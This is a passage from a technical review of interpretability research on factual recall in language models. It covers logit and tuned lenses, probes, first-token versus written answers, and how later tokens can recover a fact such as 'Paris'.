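If the model predicts "the" because the prompt doesn't make clear that a bare name should follow, solved examples should help. Lv and colleagues placed one or two completed sentences about other capitals before their prompts. In GPT-2 small, the names of the country and its capital became visible one layer earlier, and the late drop was smaller. One attention head in the ninth layer now attended from the last position to the capital named in the example. Lv and colleagues suggest that this head helps the model identify the next word as a city name. Without examples, the model tended towards "safe" tokens such as "not", which they tentatively attribute to uncertainty about the form of the answer.

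Changing the wording had a similar effect. When the prompt took the form "France's capital is", the leading candidate after the tenth layer was "located" for almost every country. The probability of the country's name at that layer was about 5%, whereas it could reach 50% with the original wording. Adding solved examples to the prompt removed the difference between the two wordings. This result favours the deflationary reading, because the fact is the same under both wordings and "France's capital is located" is an ordinary way to begin a sentence.

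However, the drop still occurs after two examples in which the capital follows "is" directly, where a good predictor of wording would have much less reason to demote the name. This fits the last MLP's constant push towards common words, which is neither directed against the fact nor an accurate prediction of the sentence.

Newer base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions, also often begin with a narrating word instead of the answer. For this reason, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) put three solved questions before every prompt in *On the Tip of the Tongue*.

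### Four kinds of prediction

A prompt about a fact doesn't guarantee that the model's next word comes from recalling the fact. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, distinguish four scenarios:

- In **generic language modelling**, the predicted word doesn't complete a fact. They exclude "the", "a" and "with" from fact completion for this reason.
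- In **guesswork**, the word is of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace, but the model doesn't repeat it when the question is rephrased.
- In **heuristics recall**, the model gives a stable answer based on a surface cue, for instance that a person with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden.
- In **exact fact recall**, the answer is correct and stable, no such cue explains it, and the fact is well known enough for the model to have memorized it.

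An answer counts as stable if it is among the model's three most probable tokens for at least five paraphrases. Saynova and colleagues estimated how well known a fact is from its subject's Wikipedia page views. For heuristics recall, they used invented people, about whom the model can't have memorized anything.

They then compared the scenarios inside GPT-2 XL, the model that wrote "the city of Paris". Blocking the last position from attending to the subject cut the probability of the predicted word by up to 80% in exact recall and by about 7% in generic language modelling. They also used causal tracing, which corrupts the subject in the prompt and then restores one internal state at a time to see how much of the prediction comes back. Exact recall depended most on middle-layer MLP states at the subject's last token, while generic predictions depended on late layers at the last position.

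In the generic scenario, the "the" that follows "The capital of France is" comes mostly from late processing that makes little use of the word "France". The last MLP's constant push in GPT-2 small fits this well. "Paris" would come from recall in the same run. Separate processes would then produce the two tokens, and their results would combine in the final scores, so no step would have to evaluate "Paris" and reject it.

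This is an extrapolation, because Saynova and colleagues did not test such prompts. Their generic examples are Wikipedia sentences whose next word begins with neither a capital letter nor a digit, and their factual prompts all start with the subject. The boundaries between the scenarios are also imprecise. A small classifier given only causal tracing results identified the right scenario in 72% of cases for GPT-2 XL, compared with 25% by chance.

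### When the written answer differs from the first token

Models trained to follow instructions may begin a reply with a word such as "Sure", but many tests still take the answer from the first token. For a multiple-choice question, the software compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and ignores everything else. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared these first-token answers with the answers six models wrote. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects, the two differed on 51.4% of questions for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Its accuracy was 41.0% by the written answer and 34.9% by the first token. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the two differed on 13.2% of questions.

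The accuracy gap is much smaller than the rate of disagreement, so when the written answer differed from the first-token choice, it often replaced one wrong choice with another or a right choice with a wrong one. Refusals also caused some of the mismatch. The small Llama model refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, even though the software could still read a letter from its first-token probabilities. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch on opinion questions in five of the six models but did not eliminate it. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers are also more robust than first-token choices to changes in the questions.

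*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two problems with reading a model's answer from its first token. The correct answer may come later in the output, or the first token may look like an answer without being one, as in "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article. The paper proposes writing the beginning of the reply for the model, so that the next token has to be the answer.

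*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most extreme example. Its prompts quote a multiple-choice question and ask the model to forecast how many of a hundred readers would answer it correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. In one case, Qwen3-4B gave the five numbers a combined next-token probability of about five in a trillion. It wrote "A", which answers the quoted question, and then "50" on the next line. Across 64 such prompts, three Qwen3 models answered the quoted question first on 62 or 63, and the forecast followed within 16 tokens on 61 to 63. An answer of the requested kind was therefore almost certain to appear soon after the first token, even though its probability as the first token was near zero.

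Guo and colleagues also checked whether the forecast was already in the scores at the first position. They rescaled the tiny probabilities of the five numbers to sum to one and tested whether higher forecasts went with correct readers. The forecasts scored 0.49 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers began the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the score rose to 0.62. So the scores at the first position held no detectable useful forecast, although the model could make a slightly informative one once it reached that part of the reply.

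A different task gave the opposite result. Models judged whether their own answers to trivia questions were true, and they were about to write "A" or "B" rather than "True" or "False". "True" and "False" had almost no probability, but their relative probabilities separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.86, about as well as the letters did after a prepared beginning (0.87). An answer's late appearance therefore doesn't show whether it was already present in the scores at the first position or the model formed it only afterwards.

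For long answers, the opening can matter very little. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports an experiment that forced models to start their solutions to maths problems with less likely first tokens. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 99.5% and its twentieth most likely about three in ten million, but its solutions were correct almost equally often with either. In the base version, however, unlikely openings led to worse solutions. A worked solution also leaves far more room to recover from an odd start than a sentence about a capital does.

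### An opening, a hedge and a false answer

The idea that the common word begins the answer explains "the" before "city of Paris", "located" after "France's capital is" and "Sure" before a chosen letter. But "Rome" after "The capital of France is" replaces the answer, and no ordinary continuation makes the sentence true. Fixing the format doesn't remove such errors. With three solved questions before each prompt, the eight main models in Ruscio and Thompson's experiment still gave at most 28% correct answers.

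The wrong letter counts in Datta and colleagues' experiment, often "1", also can't be explained as the beginnings of correct answers, because the Qwen and Gemma models did answer with a number and no correct count had two digits. The first point is worth checking because a prompt that calls for a number doesn't always get one. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) measured how likely instruction-tuned models are to reply with a bare, valid number when they have to choose one from a range. The probability ran from 21% to nearly 100% in the model and prompt combinations kept for the main analysis. A digit can also be the start of a longer number, as when "1" becomes "14", so the study takes into account whether the number ends there.

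The first word after a factual prompt can therefore play three roles. It is a grammatical opening if the answer soon follows, as in "the city of Paris". It is a hedge if the sentence names neither the right answer nor a wrong one, as in "one of the most visited places in the world" or "not on the coast". Refusals and replies such as "I don't know" also count as hedges. It is a false specific answer if it is of the right type but wrong, such as "Rome" or "1".

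These roles depend on the continuation as well as on the word. "The" is an opening in "the city of Paris", a hedge in "the largest city in the country", and the start of a false answer in "the city of Lyon". Classifying the word for a given model and prompt requires estimating $P_{n-1}(A\mid x,w)$ from many continuations and counting how often a wrong name appears instead.

Hedges are the hardest to interpret. "The capital of France is the largest city in the country" is true, and a model could write it without ever having learned the capital, or could have reliably learned the capital and write it simply because people do.

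## What it shows when an answer can be read from the middle layers

A hedge such as "the largest city in the country" doesn't show whether the model could have named Paris, so researchers also look for the name in the model's internal states. Blackwell's account of a detour starts from high logit lens percentages for "Helsinki" in the late layers of GPT-2. These percentages don't measure degrees of belief that the last layers then overruled.

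### Why a lens percentage is not a belief

The stream after the last layer is the stream after layer $l$ plus everything that the remaining layers add:

$$h^{L} = h^{l} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L}\left(a^{k}+m^{k}\right)$$

The logit lens treats the sum of the later layers' additions as zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that zero is an arbitrary choice. If the later layers add much the same vector on every prompt, training fits the unembedding to states that include this vector, and a state without it can give nonsensical results. GPT-2's last MLP adds a constant of this kind, which pushes the output towards common words on every prompt about capitals. A reading taken before that layer leaves the constant out, so part of the high score for "Paris" is due only to where the reading is taken.

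Middle layers also use different coordinates from the last one. Belrose and colleagues compared how the components of the residual stream vary together at each layer of Pythia 12B, and found that these patterns were less alike the further apart two layers were. A direction that the unembedding maps to "Paris" may therefore carry other information twenty layers earlier. In more than half of the layers of the open models BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token is often just the last word the model read. The lens works reasonably well on GPT-2.

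The mismatch can also cause the lens to miss an answer that is present. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) applied the logit lens to models that process other kinds of input as well as text. In three of them, the lens showed almost no trace of the correct answer at any layer, but classifiers trained on the same states recovered the relevant signal with 83–99% accuracy. A low lens reading is therefore weak evidence that a fact is absent. Lincroft and colleagues similarly point out that information the model relies on may never rank near the top of the lens's output.

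Softmax exaggerates small differences in logits. Suppose that every other token in GPT-2's vocabulary has a logit of 0. "Paris" then has a probability of 6% with a logit of 8, 30% with a logit of 10 and 90% with a logit of 13. If a layer lowers the logit from 13 to 8, the drop in probability looks like deletion on a plot, but "Paris" still ranks first among 50,257 tokens. The final normalization can add to the distortion because it brings a short middle-layer vector to the same scale as a long one.

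The argument against calling these readings beliefs is that they are biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the averages of the real output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, another open model, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits. A rational agent's beliefs don't move in a predictable direction, because the agent would already have allowed for the move. In all 20,000 of Upadhyay's prompts, the correct answer's score fell in layer 12 of GPT-2 small. If that count is right, anyone who saw 35% for "Berlin" before layer 12 could have known that the figure was too high.

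### A lens that allows for the later layers

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced, corrects for both the missing additions and the different coordinates. For each layer it first translates the state with a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$, then applies the usual last steps:

$$z^{(l)}_{\text{tuned}} = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_l h^{l} + b_l)$$

Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ over a large amount of text to bring the resulting distribution as close as possible to the model's final output. The training target never includes the correct answers, so training doesn't reward the translator for supplying facts that the model lacks. The tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens and with much less bias.

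Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens depends on the same parts of the state as the model does. They identified which directions in layer 18 of a smaller Pythia model most influenced the tuned lens, then erased them one at a time in the model itself. Erasing the directions that influenced the lens more also tended to change the model's output more (rank correlation 0.89).

The tuned lens provides less clear evidence about timing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, under the tuned lens, factual information often emerges much earlier than the logit lens suggests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a translator trained to match the final output may skip the intermediate steps and produce something that only resembles the end result.

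This is a serious drawback for the study of suppressed answers. If GPT-2's last layer raises common words on every prompt, the translator for layer 11 can learn to raise them in advance, through the constant $b_l$. A tuned lens on the France prompt would probably show a lower peak for "Paris" and a smaller fall than the logit lens does. The logit lens shows which words the state favours if the remaining layers are skipped, while the tuned lens predicts what the model will probably write from that state.

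Some late declines remain after the correction. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models a sentence-comparison task, preceded by examples with wrong labels. Accuracy measured with the tuned lens peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the output. The late layers in these runs replaced better predictions with worse ones that followed the false examples, which is more than a routine adjustment.

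### What a trained probe can add by itself

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states to recover some property, such as a word's part of speech. Unlike the tuned lens, it learns from correct answers, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model represents.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to test whether a probe reads information from a model or learns the task itself. They trained probes to recover parts of speech from ELMo, an earlier language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kinds of probe on those labels. Nothing in ELMo corresponds to the random labels, so a probe can only memorize them word by word. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one.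 A linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum, scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the linear probe's score is much stronger evidence about ELMo because that probe was worse at memorizing labels. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's scores on the two tasks its selectivity.

Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer may make it easier for a probe to recognize the word and look up a memorized label. A similar concern applies to Datta and colleagues' letter-count classifier. The word "distribution" always contains the same number of i's, so a probe that recognizes words from its training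 can give the right count even if the model never counted the letters.

The control also has weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that it gives "love" the same label everywhere, although the word can be a noun or a verb, so the best strategy for the random task is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a model with random weights, and accuracy dropped substantially. Changing the model should have made little difference if the control measured only the probe's capacity to memorize. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) adds that probes can recover a good deal even from random features. A failed probe is also hard to interpret. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes in its review of this literature that failure shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the point where the researchers looked.

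Finding information with a probe, even a selective one, does not show that the output depends on it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a set of internal patterns that it calls the J-space. Once "France" appears there, Claude can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. But when researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it lost higher-order functions and still interacted normally. Anthropic also says that recalling simple facts does not involve the J-space.

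### Wrong answers with a readable correct answer

Ruscio and Thompson combined these methods in the most careful study of the gap between what a reader can recover and what a model writes. They used PopQA, a set of short factual questions such as where a person was born, and eight models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families with one to eight billion parameters. Each model answered 500 questions, and they trained the readers on another 1,500. A question counted as a failure if the answer token did not have the highest score among tokens that contain a letter or digit. Each model failed on between 358 and 426 questions.

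For each failure, Ruscio and Thompson looked at the layers between 40% and 90% of the model's depth. They counted the correct answer as readable if its best score in these layers was higher than the best score of every decoy. The decoys were up to eight answers to other questions about the same relation, such as other people's birthplaces for a question about a birthplace. A state that merely favours place names would raise the decoys' scores as well as the correct answer's. The test is less demanding than Blackwell's observation, since the correct answer only has to beat up to eight alternatives rather than the whole vocabulary.

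They used a logit lens, a version of the tuned lens, and a probe trained to pick out correct answers from decoys. As a control, they trained an identical probe with a randomly chosen candidate marked as correct.

| Reader | Failures with a readable correct answer, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8% |
| Tuned reader | 33.3–42.5% |
| Trained probe | 27.2–30.8% |
| Probe trained on random labels | 10.0–14.9% |
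| All three real readers together | 9.8–16.0% |

Random guessing among nine candidates would be right 11% of the time, and the control probe does about that well. The real readers are right two to four times as often, so in a substantial minority of failures the middle layers carried information that favoured the right answer.

Which failures count as readable often depends on the reader. Of the failures that were readable with either the logit lens or the tuned reader, only 36–59% were readable with both. The overlap is still greater than chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, 13.4% of failures were readable with all three readers, compared with the 4.6% expected if the readers were independent and had the same success rates. Because the results depend on the reader, Ruscio and Thompson always name the one used and reject describing readability as a belief state. With any single reader, most failures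 showed no sign of the answer.

An earlier version of the study contained an error that is easy to repeat. Common software applies the final normalization to the last stored state, and Ruscio and Thompson normalized that state again before applying the unembedding. In a check with 50 questions per model, the doubly normalized state gave the model's actual top token in 16–88% of cases, compared with 96–100% after the correction. The error had led them to divide models into two types, according to whether strengthening the answer or weakening its rival would fix a mistake. They withdrew this conclusion.

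The same mistake in a lens plot would distort only the last layer, where Upadhyay locates every drop in GPT-2 small. His post doesn't give enough detail to rule this mistake out. The evidence for the drop doesn't depend on his result, though, because Lv and colleagues changed the drop by intervening on the model. A simple safeguard is to check that the lens reproduces the model's real output at the last layer, as *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) did for every prompt in its own lens analysis.

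### Giving the correct answer more support

Ruscio and Thompson describe each failure by its selection margin, the answer's logit minus that of its strongest rival:

$$M = z_a - z_b$$

The model ranks the answer first if the margin is positive. The answer's logit is itself a product:

$$z_a = \langle h, u_a\rangle\,\lVert W_U[a]\rVert$$

Here $h$ is the normalized final state, $u_a$ is the direction of the answer's row in the unembedding, and $\lVert W_U[a]\rVert$ is the length of that row. The length is fixed for each token, so only the first factor, which they call the answer's support, depends on the prompt. They then asked what would happen if the failed answer had the support $T$ that is typical of the model's correct answers. The edit moves the final state just far enough along the answer's direction:

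$$h' = h + \left(T-\langle h,u_a\rangle\right)u_a$$

With $T$ set to the median of successful answers, the correct token came first in 83.0–92.2% of failures. A shift of the same size in a random direction did this in at most 0.6%. Lowering the rival to the level typical of successes worked in 2.6–7.6% of cases. In five newer Qwen3 models, the success rate of the main edit ranged from 47.0% in the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) to 85.4% in the largest (14 billion).

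These high rates don't show that the models had the answers. The edit uses the correct answer to decide which direction to strengthen, so it can only correct errors that someone has already identified. The random control is also lenient because a random direction favours no particular word. A stricter comparison would give the same support to a wrong city, and the formula suggests that the model would often output that city too. The edit shows that the correct answer had too little support in the final state, but it doesn't show why.

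Ruscio and Thompson paired each failure whose answer the logit lens could read with an unreadable one that had nearly the same margin. The readable answers recovered less often in all eight models, and the difference was statistically clear in five. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, 75.2% of the readable answers recovered, compared with 91.5% of the unreadable ones. This suggests that the readable answers had not almost reached the output, because then they should have been the easiest to repair.

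The design of the edit may account for part of this. Suppose the edit raises every answer's logit to 20. An answer at 12 with a rival at 15 will win, but an answer at 18 with a rival at 21 will still lose, although both started three points behind. In the Qwen3 models, readable answers started with more support than their unreadable partners, and their original rivals more often stayed ahead after the edit. However, the rivals' support was not clearly higher, and Ruscio and Thompson don't claim that stronger rivals explain the difference. They also call the comparison for the eight main models provisional, because their software matched records by question text and some questions occur more than once. The Qwen3 runs, which used proper identifiers, show the same pattern, so readability at least gives no advantage under this edit.

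Word frequency does little to explain the failures. The final state averaged over all 500 questions already scored the wrong token above the correct one in 66.9–82.1% of failures, and its token scores rise with frequency. But removing the direction associated with frequency recovered the answer in only 1.7–5.4% of cases. By contrast, cancelling the last layer's general push towards common words in GPT-2 small had raised the capital's probability almost fivefold. Correcting most PopQA failures apparently requires more support for the specific fact.

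The edit also fixes only the first token. When the models continued from the edited state with no further changes, they produced a correct full answer in 30.5–38.0% of failures. A model that has just written "San" can still name the wrong Californian city. If the whole answer had been available and only its first token had been ranked too low, supplying that token should have been enough for the model to complete the answer. In most failures it was not, so the ranking of the first token was not the only obstacle.

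### What changes when the same question succeeds

The models got some facts right in one prompt format and wrong in another, for instance right with "Question:" and "Answer:" but wrong with "Q:" and "A:". Ruscio and Thompson found between 18 and 45 such pairs of prompts per model. The fact and its frequency in the training text are the same within each pair, so neither can explain the difference.

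They copied the state at the last position of the successful prompt into the failing one, at the start of the last quarter of the layers, and let the model finish. The correct token then ranked first in 55.6–88.9% of the failing prompts. When the copied state came from a successful prompt about another fact, the correct token ranked first in 0–12.0%. The copied state therefore carried information about the specific fact, not just a general tendency to answer.

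This result also indicates that, in these pairs, most of the shortfall was already there before the last quarter of the layers. After the copied states passed through the failing run's late layers, the right answer usually ranked first. If those layers removed correct answers whenever the prompt had the unfavourable format, they should have removed the copied answers too. Late layers may still treat a weakly supported answer differently from a strongly supported one. They can also add support for the right answer, since copying only the outputs of the late MLPs worked in 50.0–90.0% of cases.

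Ruscio and Thompson also tested whether the model uses what the lens reads. For failures with a readable answer, they removed the answer's direction from the state at the layer where the lens read it most strongly. The final margin fell by 1.4–3.5 logits, while removing an equal amount along a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. This analysis has the same matching problem in the main models, but it gave similar results in Qwen3. The readable trace therefore continued to support the correct answer up to the output, but not strongly enough for the model to give that answer.

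These results come from one set of questions and from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the transfers were tested on small samples. The transfers are still better evidence than a lens plot because they change the model's states and measure the result.

### Words that a model must not mention

An answer can also be readable when the model successfully avoids saying it. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) named *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* after a psychology experiment in which being told not to think of a white bear can make the thought more prominent. They gave Llama-3.1-8B tasks such as "Describe an arctic environment." Different versions of the prompt added nothing, asked the model to include a white bear, banned the white bear by name, banned "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", or banned something unrelated such as flowers. They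 used 17 concepts and 136 contexts in all.

Linear probes then scored how strongly the model's states indicated the concept. The score at layer 1, with states averaged over all token positions, was 0.79 under the ban and 0.16 when the prompt didn't mention the concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati analyzed only outputs that avoided the word, and conclude that the concept can still be recovered even when the model obeys.

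The simplest explanation is that the ban contains the word. At the positions of the concept's own tokens, the probe scored 0.80 even at layer 0, before the model had processed the text, whether the prompt banned the concept or asked the model to include it. The indirect ban is a better control because it describes the concept without naming it, and the concept still scored 0.67 at the last layer. But the description also gives the model information about the concept. The study has no version that gives the description without the ban, so it can't separate the effect of the ban from the effect of the words.

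Readings from the last token alone should be closer to what drives the next word. Under the ban, this score peaked at 0.67 in layer 3 and then faded in the deeper layers, compared with 0.39 with no mention of the concept and 0.37 with a request to include it. It makes little sense for an explicit request to score below no mention at all. The concept's position in the instruction probably affects the score, since "Do not mention white bear." ends with the concept and "Include white bear in the description." does not. Ramnauth and Scassellati also don't report a probe trained on random labels.

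The evidence that the model obeyed is weaker than it first appears, because the reported rate of zero forbidden words under the direct ban comes from an analysis that excluded outputs containing them and kept 375 of 408. If the other 33 all named the concept, the true rate was about 8%, only slightly lower than the 10% in prompts without any ban. The remaining outputs were slightly closer in meaning to the concept than outputs from prompts that didn't mention it (by 0.012 on a similarity scale), and less close than outputs under an unrelated ban by almost the same amount. The second comparison is uneven because the outputs under the unrelated ban still included some that named the concept.

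*Semantic Gravity Wells* provides a closer parallel to the France prompt. It used the logit lens to track the next-token probability of a banned word through a 28-layer model. The probability stayed near zero until about layer 21. It then peaked around layer 25 and fell when the model avoided the word, but kept rising when the model produced it. A high probability at layer 25 was therefore compatible with either outcome.

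### Readable answers that do not come back

Being able to read an answer from a middle layer is evidence that the answer has not been lost at that position and layer. If a readout method with proper controls can distinguish "Paris" from other capitals at layer 30, the state at layer 30 still contains the information that distinguishes Paris. This doesn't show that later layers keep that information or that the name will appear later in the sentence.

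Ruscio and Thompson's data allow a rough check of the second point. They counted an output as correct if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in its first 16 tokens, so an answer that returned after a different opening would have counted. The eight main models produced 808 correct outputs in total, and all but 13 began with the first token of an accepted answer. The correct answer was readable with the logit lens in about 1,000 failures. Even if all 13 late answers came from those failures, only slightly more than 1% of the readable answers returned.

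The prompt format keeps this figure low. The prompts asked for a short factual answer and showed three examples, so a model that had written the wrong city was unlikely to go on and name the right one. After "The capital of France is the", the name can still follow. Whether it does depends on the words already written and on what information later positions can get from earlier ones. A reading at the position of "is" can't measure either of these.

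## How later words can reach a fact the first word did not give

Once GPT-2 has written "the", the next word comes from a new run of the model, which can use the computation at "is" only through the cached keys and values. At position $t$, layer $l$ computes them as

$$k_t^{l}=W_K^{l}\,\mathrm{LN}(h_t^{l-1}),\qquad v_t^{l}=W_V^{l}\,\mathrm{LN}(h_t^{l-1})$$

where $W_K^{l}$ and $W_V^{l}$ are weight matrices and $\mathrm{LN}$ is the layer's own normalization. Nothing that this layer or a later one adds at the position can affect these two vectors.

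### What the last layer adds at a position

In a model with $L$ layers, the last layer computes its keys and values from $h^{L-1}$, so no later position attends to what that layer adds.

Imagine two copies of GPT-2 small that process "The capital of France is". In one copy, a researcher cancels everything that layer 12 adds at "is", and "Paris" ranks first. In the other, the researcher changes nothing, and "the" ranks first. The researcher then appends "the" to both texts by hand. From here on, the copies have the same text and the same cached vectors, so they assign the same probability to every continuation. With $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ for the first word after it and $t$ for the position of "is",

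$$\frac{\partial\,p(y_2,\dots,y_n\mid x,y_1)}{\partial\,(a_t^{L}+m_t^{L})}=0$$

This follows from the architecture, so it holds for any weights. If a drop happens entirely in the last layer, as most of it does in GPT-2 small, it can make the fact unavailable to later positions only by changing the first word.

The last layer runs again at every later position, and it can lower the score of "Paris" there too. For GPT-2 to output "Paris" after "the city of", the score must still be high enough after another drop at the position of "of".

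### When several layers lower the answer

According to Blackwell, "Helsinki" falls somewhere in the seven layers after layer 41 in GPT-2 XL. If each of those layers lowers the name a little, then at later positions layers 1 to 42 still read states from before any reduction. Layer 43 reads a state with one reduction, and layer 48 reads a state with six. No layer at a later position reads the reduction that layer 48 makes.

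A lower score doesn't necessarily leave less for a later position to read. Suppose a late layer adds the same vector $c$ at "is" whichever country the prompt names. If we ignore the normalization, which mainly rescales the vectors, the values for two countries then differ by

$$W_V(h_{\text{France}}+c)-W_V(h_{\text{Finland}}+c)=W_V(h_{\text{France}}-h_{\text{Finland}})$$

Adding the same constant to the values for France and Finland doesn't change the difference between them, so whatever distinguished the two is still there. Lv and colleagues found constant vectors of this kind in the MLPs of GPT-2 and OPT. These vectors can greatly lower the score of "Paris" without making it any harder to distinguish from "Helsinki".

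To remove the fact from what later positions can read, a layer would have to add a different vector for each country. For France, the vector would have to cancel whatever marks the capital as Paris. The keys and values from earlier layers would still be intact, because the software never goes back to change them. Changing the keys could block the fact more effectively. If an added vector makes later positions attend less to "is", they get little from its value even when the value is intact.

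### Three routes to "Paris" after "the city of"

After writing "the city of", a model can reach "Paris" in three ways, which can work together. It can look up the capital again, attending from "of" to "France" and retrieving the answer from its weights, as it did at "is". It can copy the answer its middle layers had already worked out at "is". Or it can infer the name from the new words, since "the city of" calls for the name of a city.

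Blackwell's detour requires the stored answer. With a fresh lookup, the name could return even if the computation at "is" had failed completely.

A stored answer has few layers in which to be useful. Take a 12-layer model in which the answer first appears in the stream at "is" after layer 10:

| Layer at the position of "of" | State it can read at "is" | Does that state contain the answer? |
|---|---|---|
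| 1 to 10 | before layer 1 to after layer 9 | no |
| 11 | after layer 10 | yes |
| 12 | after layer 11 | yes, unless layer 11 has removed it |
| none | after layer 12 | no layer reads this state |

Only the last two layers, 11 and 12, can copy the answer from "is" to "of". Either layer can copy it directly, or layer 11 can copy it to "the" and layer 12 can copy it from there to "of". A route through two intermediate positions would need a third layer. In general, if an answer appears after layer $f$ of a model with $L$ layers, $L-f$ layers can read it.

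The word "France" does not have this limit, because its position has cached keys and values at all 12 layers, and these do not change as the model writes more.

In GPT-2 small, even fewer layers remain to copy the answer. The capital overtakes the country only in the MLP of layer 11, so for most countries only layer 12 can read the finished answer. To copy it, the model would need a last-layer head that attends to "is" and copies the name of a city, and Lv and colleagues report no such head. To look the capital up again at "of", the model can reuse the two heads that fetched the country's name at "is", since the same weights are available there. Copying is easier in GPT-2 XL, where seven layers follow layer 41.

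The new words can make "Paris" more likely by lowering the logits of competing tokens such as "the", although they cannot single out Paris by themselves, since "the city of" fits London equally well. In the two-token vocabulary used earlier, logits of 10 for "Paris" and 12 for "the" after "is" give "Paris" a probability of 12%. After "the city of", a second "the" is unlikely. If its logit is now 5 and the lookup again gives "Paris" a logit of 10, the probability of "Paris" rises to 99%, even though its own logit is the same as before.

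### How GPT-2 XL gets a fact from its subject

The best evidence for the lookup comes from Geva and colleagues, who studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only prompts the model completed correctly. They applied attention knockout to the last position, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

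Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35–45%. This suggests that information about what is being asked reaches the last position first, and the answer then comes from the subject.

By that time, the subject's position contains much more than the subject's name. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top logit lens tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Geva and colleagues took the top 50 tokens at the subject's last position and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Cancelling ten consecutive early MLPs at that position reduced the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

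At the subject's position, the specific answer ranked only about 1,000th on average out of some 50,000 tokens. Attention usually extracts it at the last position. In 68.2% of the prompts, at least one attention layer added a vector at the last position whose top token was the model's final answer. The MLPs did this in 31.3%. When the researchers blocked attention to the subject, the attention rate fell to 30.2%. The rate fell by up to half when they gave attention the subject's states from early layers instead of later ones, so extraction depends on the work that the early MLPs do at the subject.

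These results mean that a fresh lookup repeats only part of the work. The model has already built up its information about "France" at that word's position and cached it, so at "of" it only has to extract the capital again. "Paris" may therefore depend on cached information even if none of it comes from "is".

Geva and colleagues didn't test positions after an opening such as "the city of", because the answer was the next token in all their prompts. Their method can also miss some of the information flow, since a word's content may reach other positions before the blocked layers. They blocked windows of several layers to reduce this leakage, but in the France case the position of "is" could still pass on what it had received from "France" in earlier layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), which compares several architectures, confirms the role of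 early MLPs in GPT-style models but finds that in Qwen models, attention holds more of the factual associations than the MLPs do.

### When a model lists several answers

Lists can test whether models keep unused answers for later, because the model has to write one correct answer while others are still to come. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked chat versions of Llama 3 (eight billion parameters) and Mistral (seven billion) for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They analyzed only lists with three correct answers, such as Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou for China. About 70% of the country lists qualified, but only 10–15% of the song and film lists did.

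At every step, the MLPs raised the scores of all three answers from the middle layers onward, including any that the model had already written. From about layer 28 of 32, both attention and the MLPs lowered the scores of the answers already written, so a new answer scored highest.

To find out which words this depends on, Yan and Jia added noise either to the subject or to the earlier answers and then restored individual states. Restoring the most important states raised the probability of the next answer by about 55 percentage points or more in both cases. They also blocked the last position from attending to these words and compared the MLPs' output with and without the block:

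| Blocked words | Support for answers still to come | Effect on answers already given |
|---|---|---|
| The subject, such as "China" | falls | also lose support |
| Earlier answers, such as "Beijing" | falls, but by less | the MLPs lower them less |

The model thus reads the subject and raises all the answers again at each step, so it doesn't have to store "Shanghai" while it writes "Beijing".

The smaller effect of the earlier answers is harder to explain. Yan and Jia suggest that the model may reuse computations from previous steps, when it had already promoted the answers it has not yet given. That would be the kind of stored answer Blackwell's detour requires. But the model chose "Beijing" at the position just before it, where the text ended in "1.", and the blocked positions were those of "Beijing" itself. Because that word alone suggests other Chinese cities, blocking it cannot show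 whether the model infers later answers from the new word or reuses the earlier computation.

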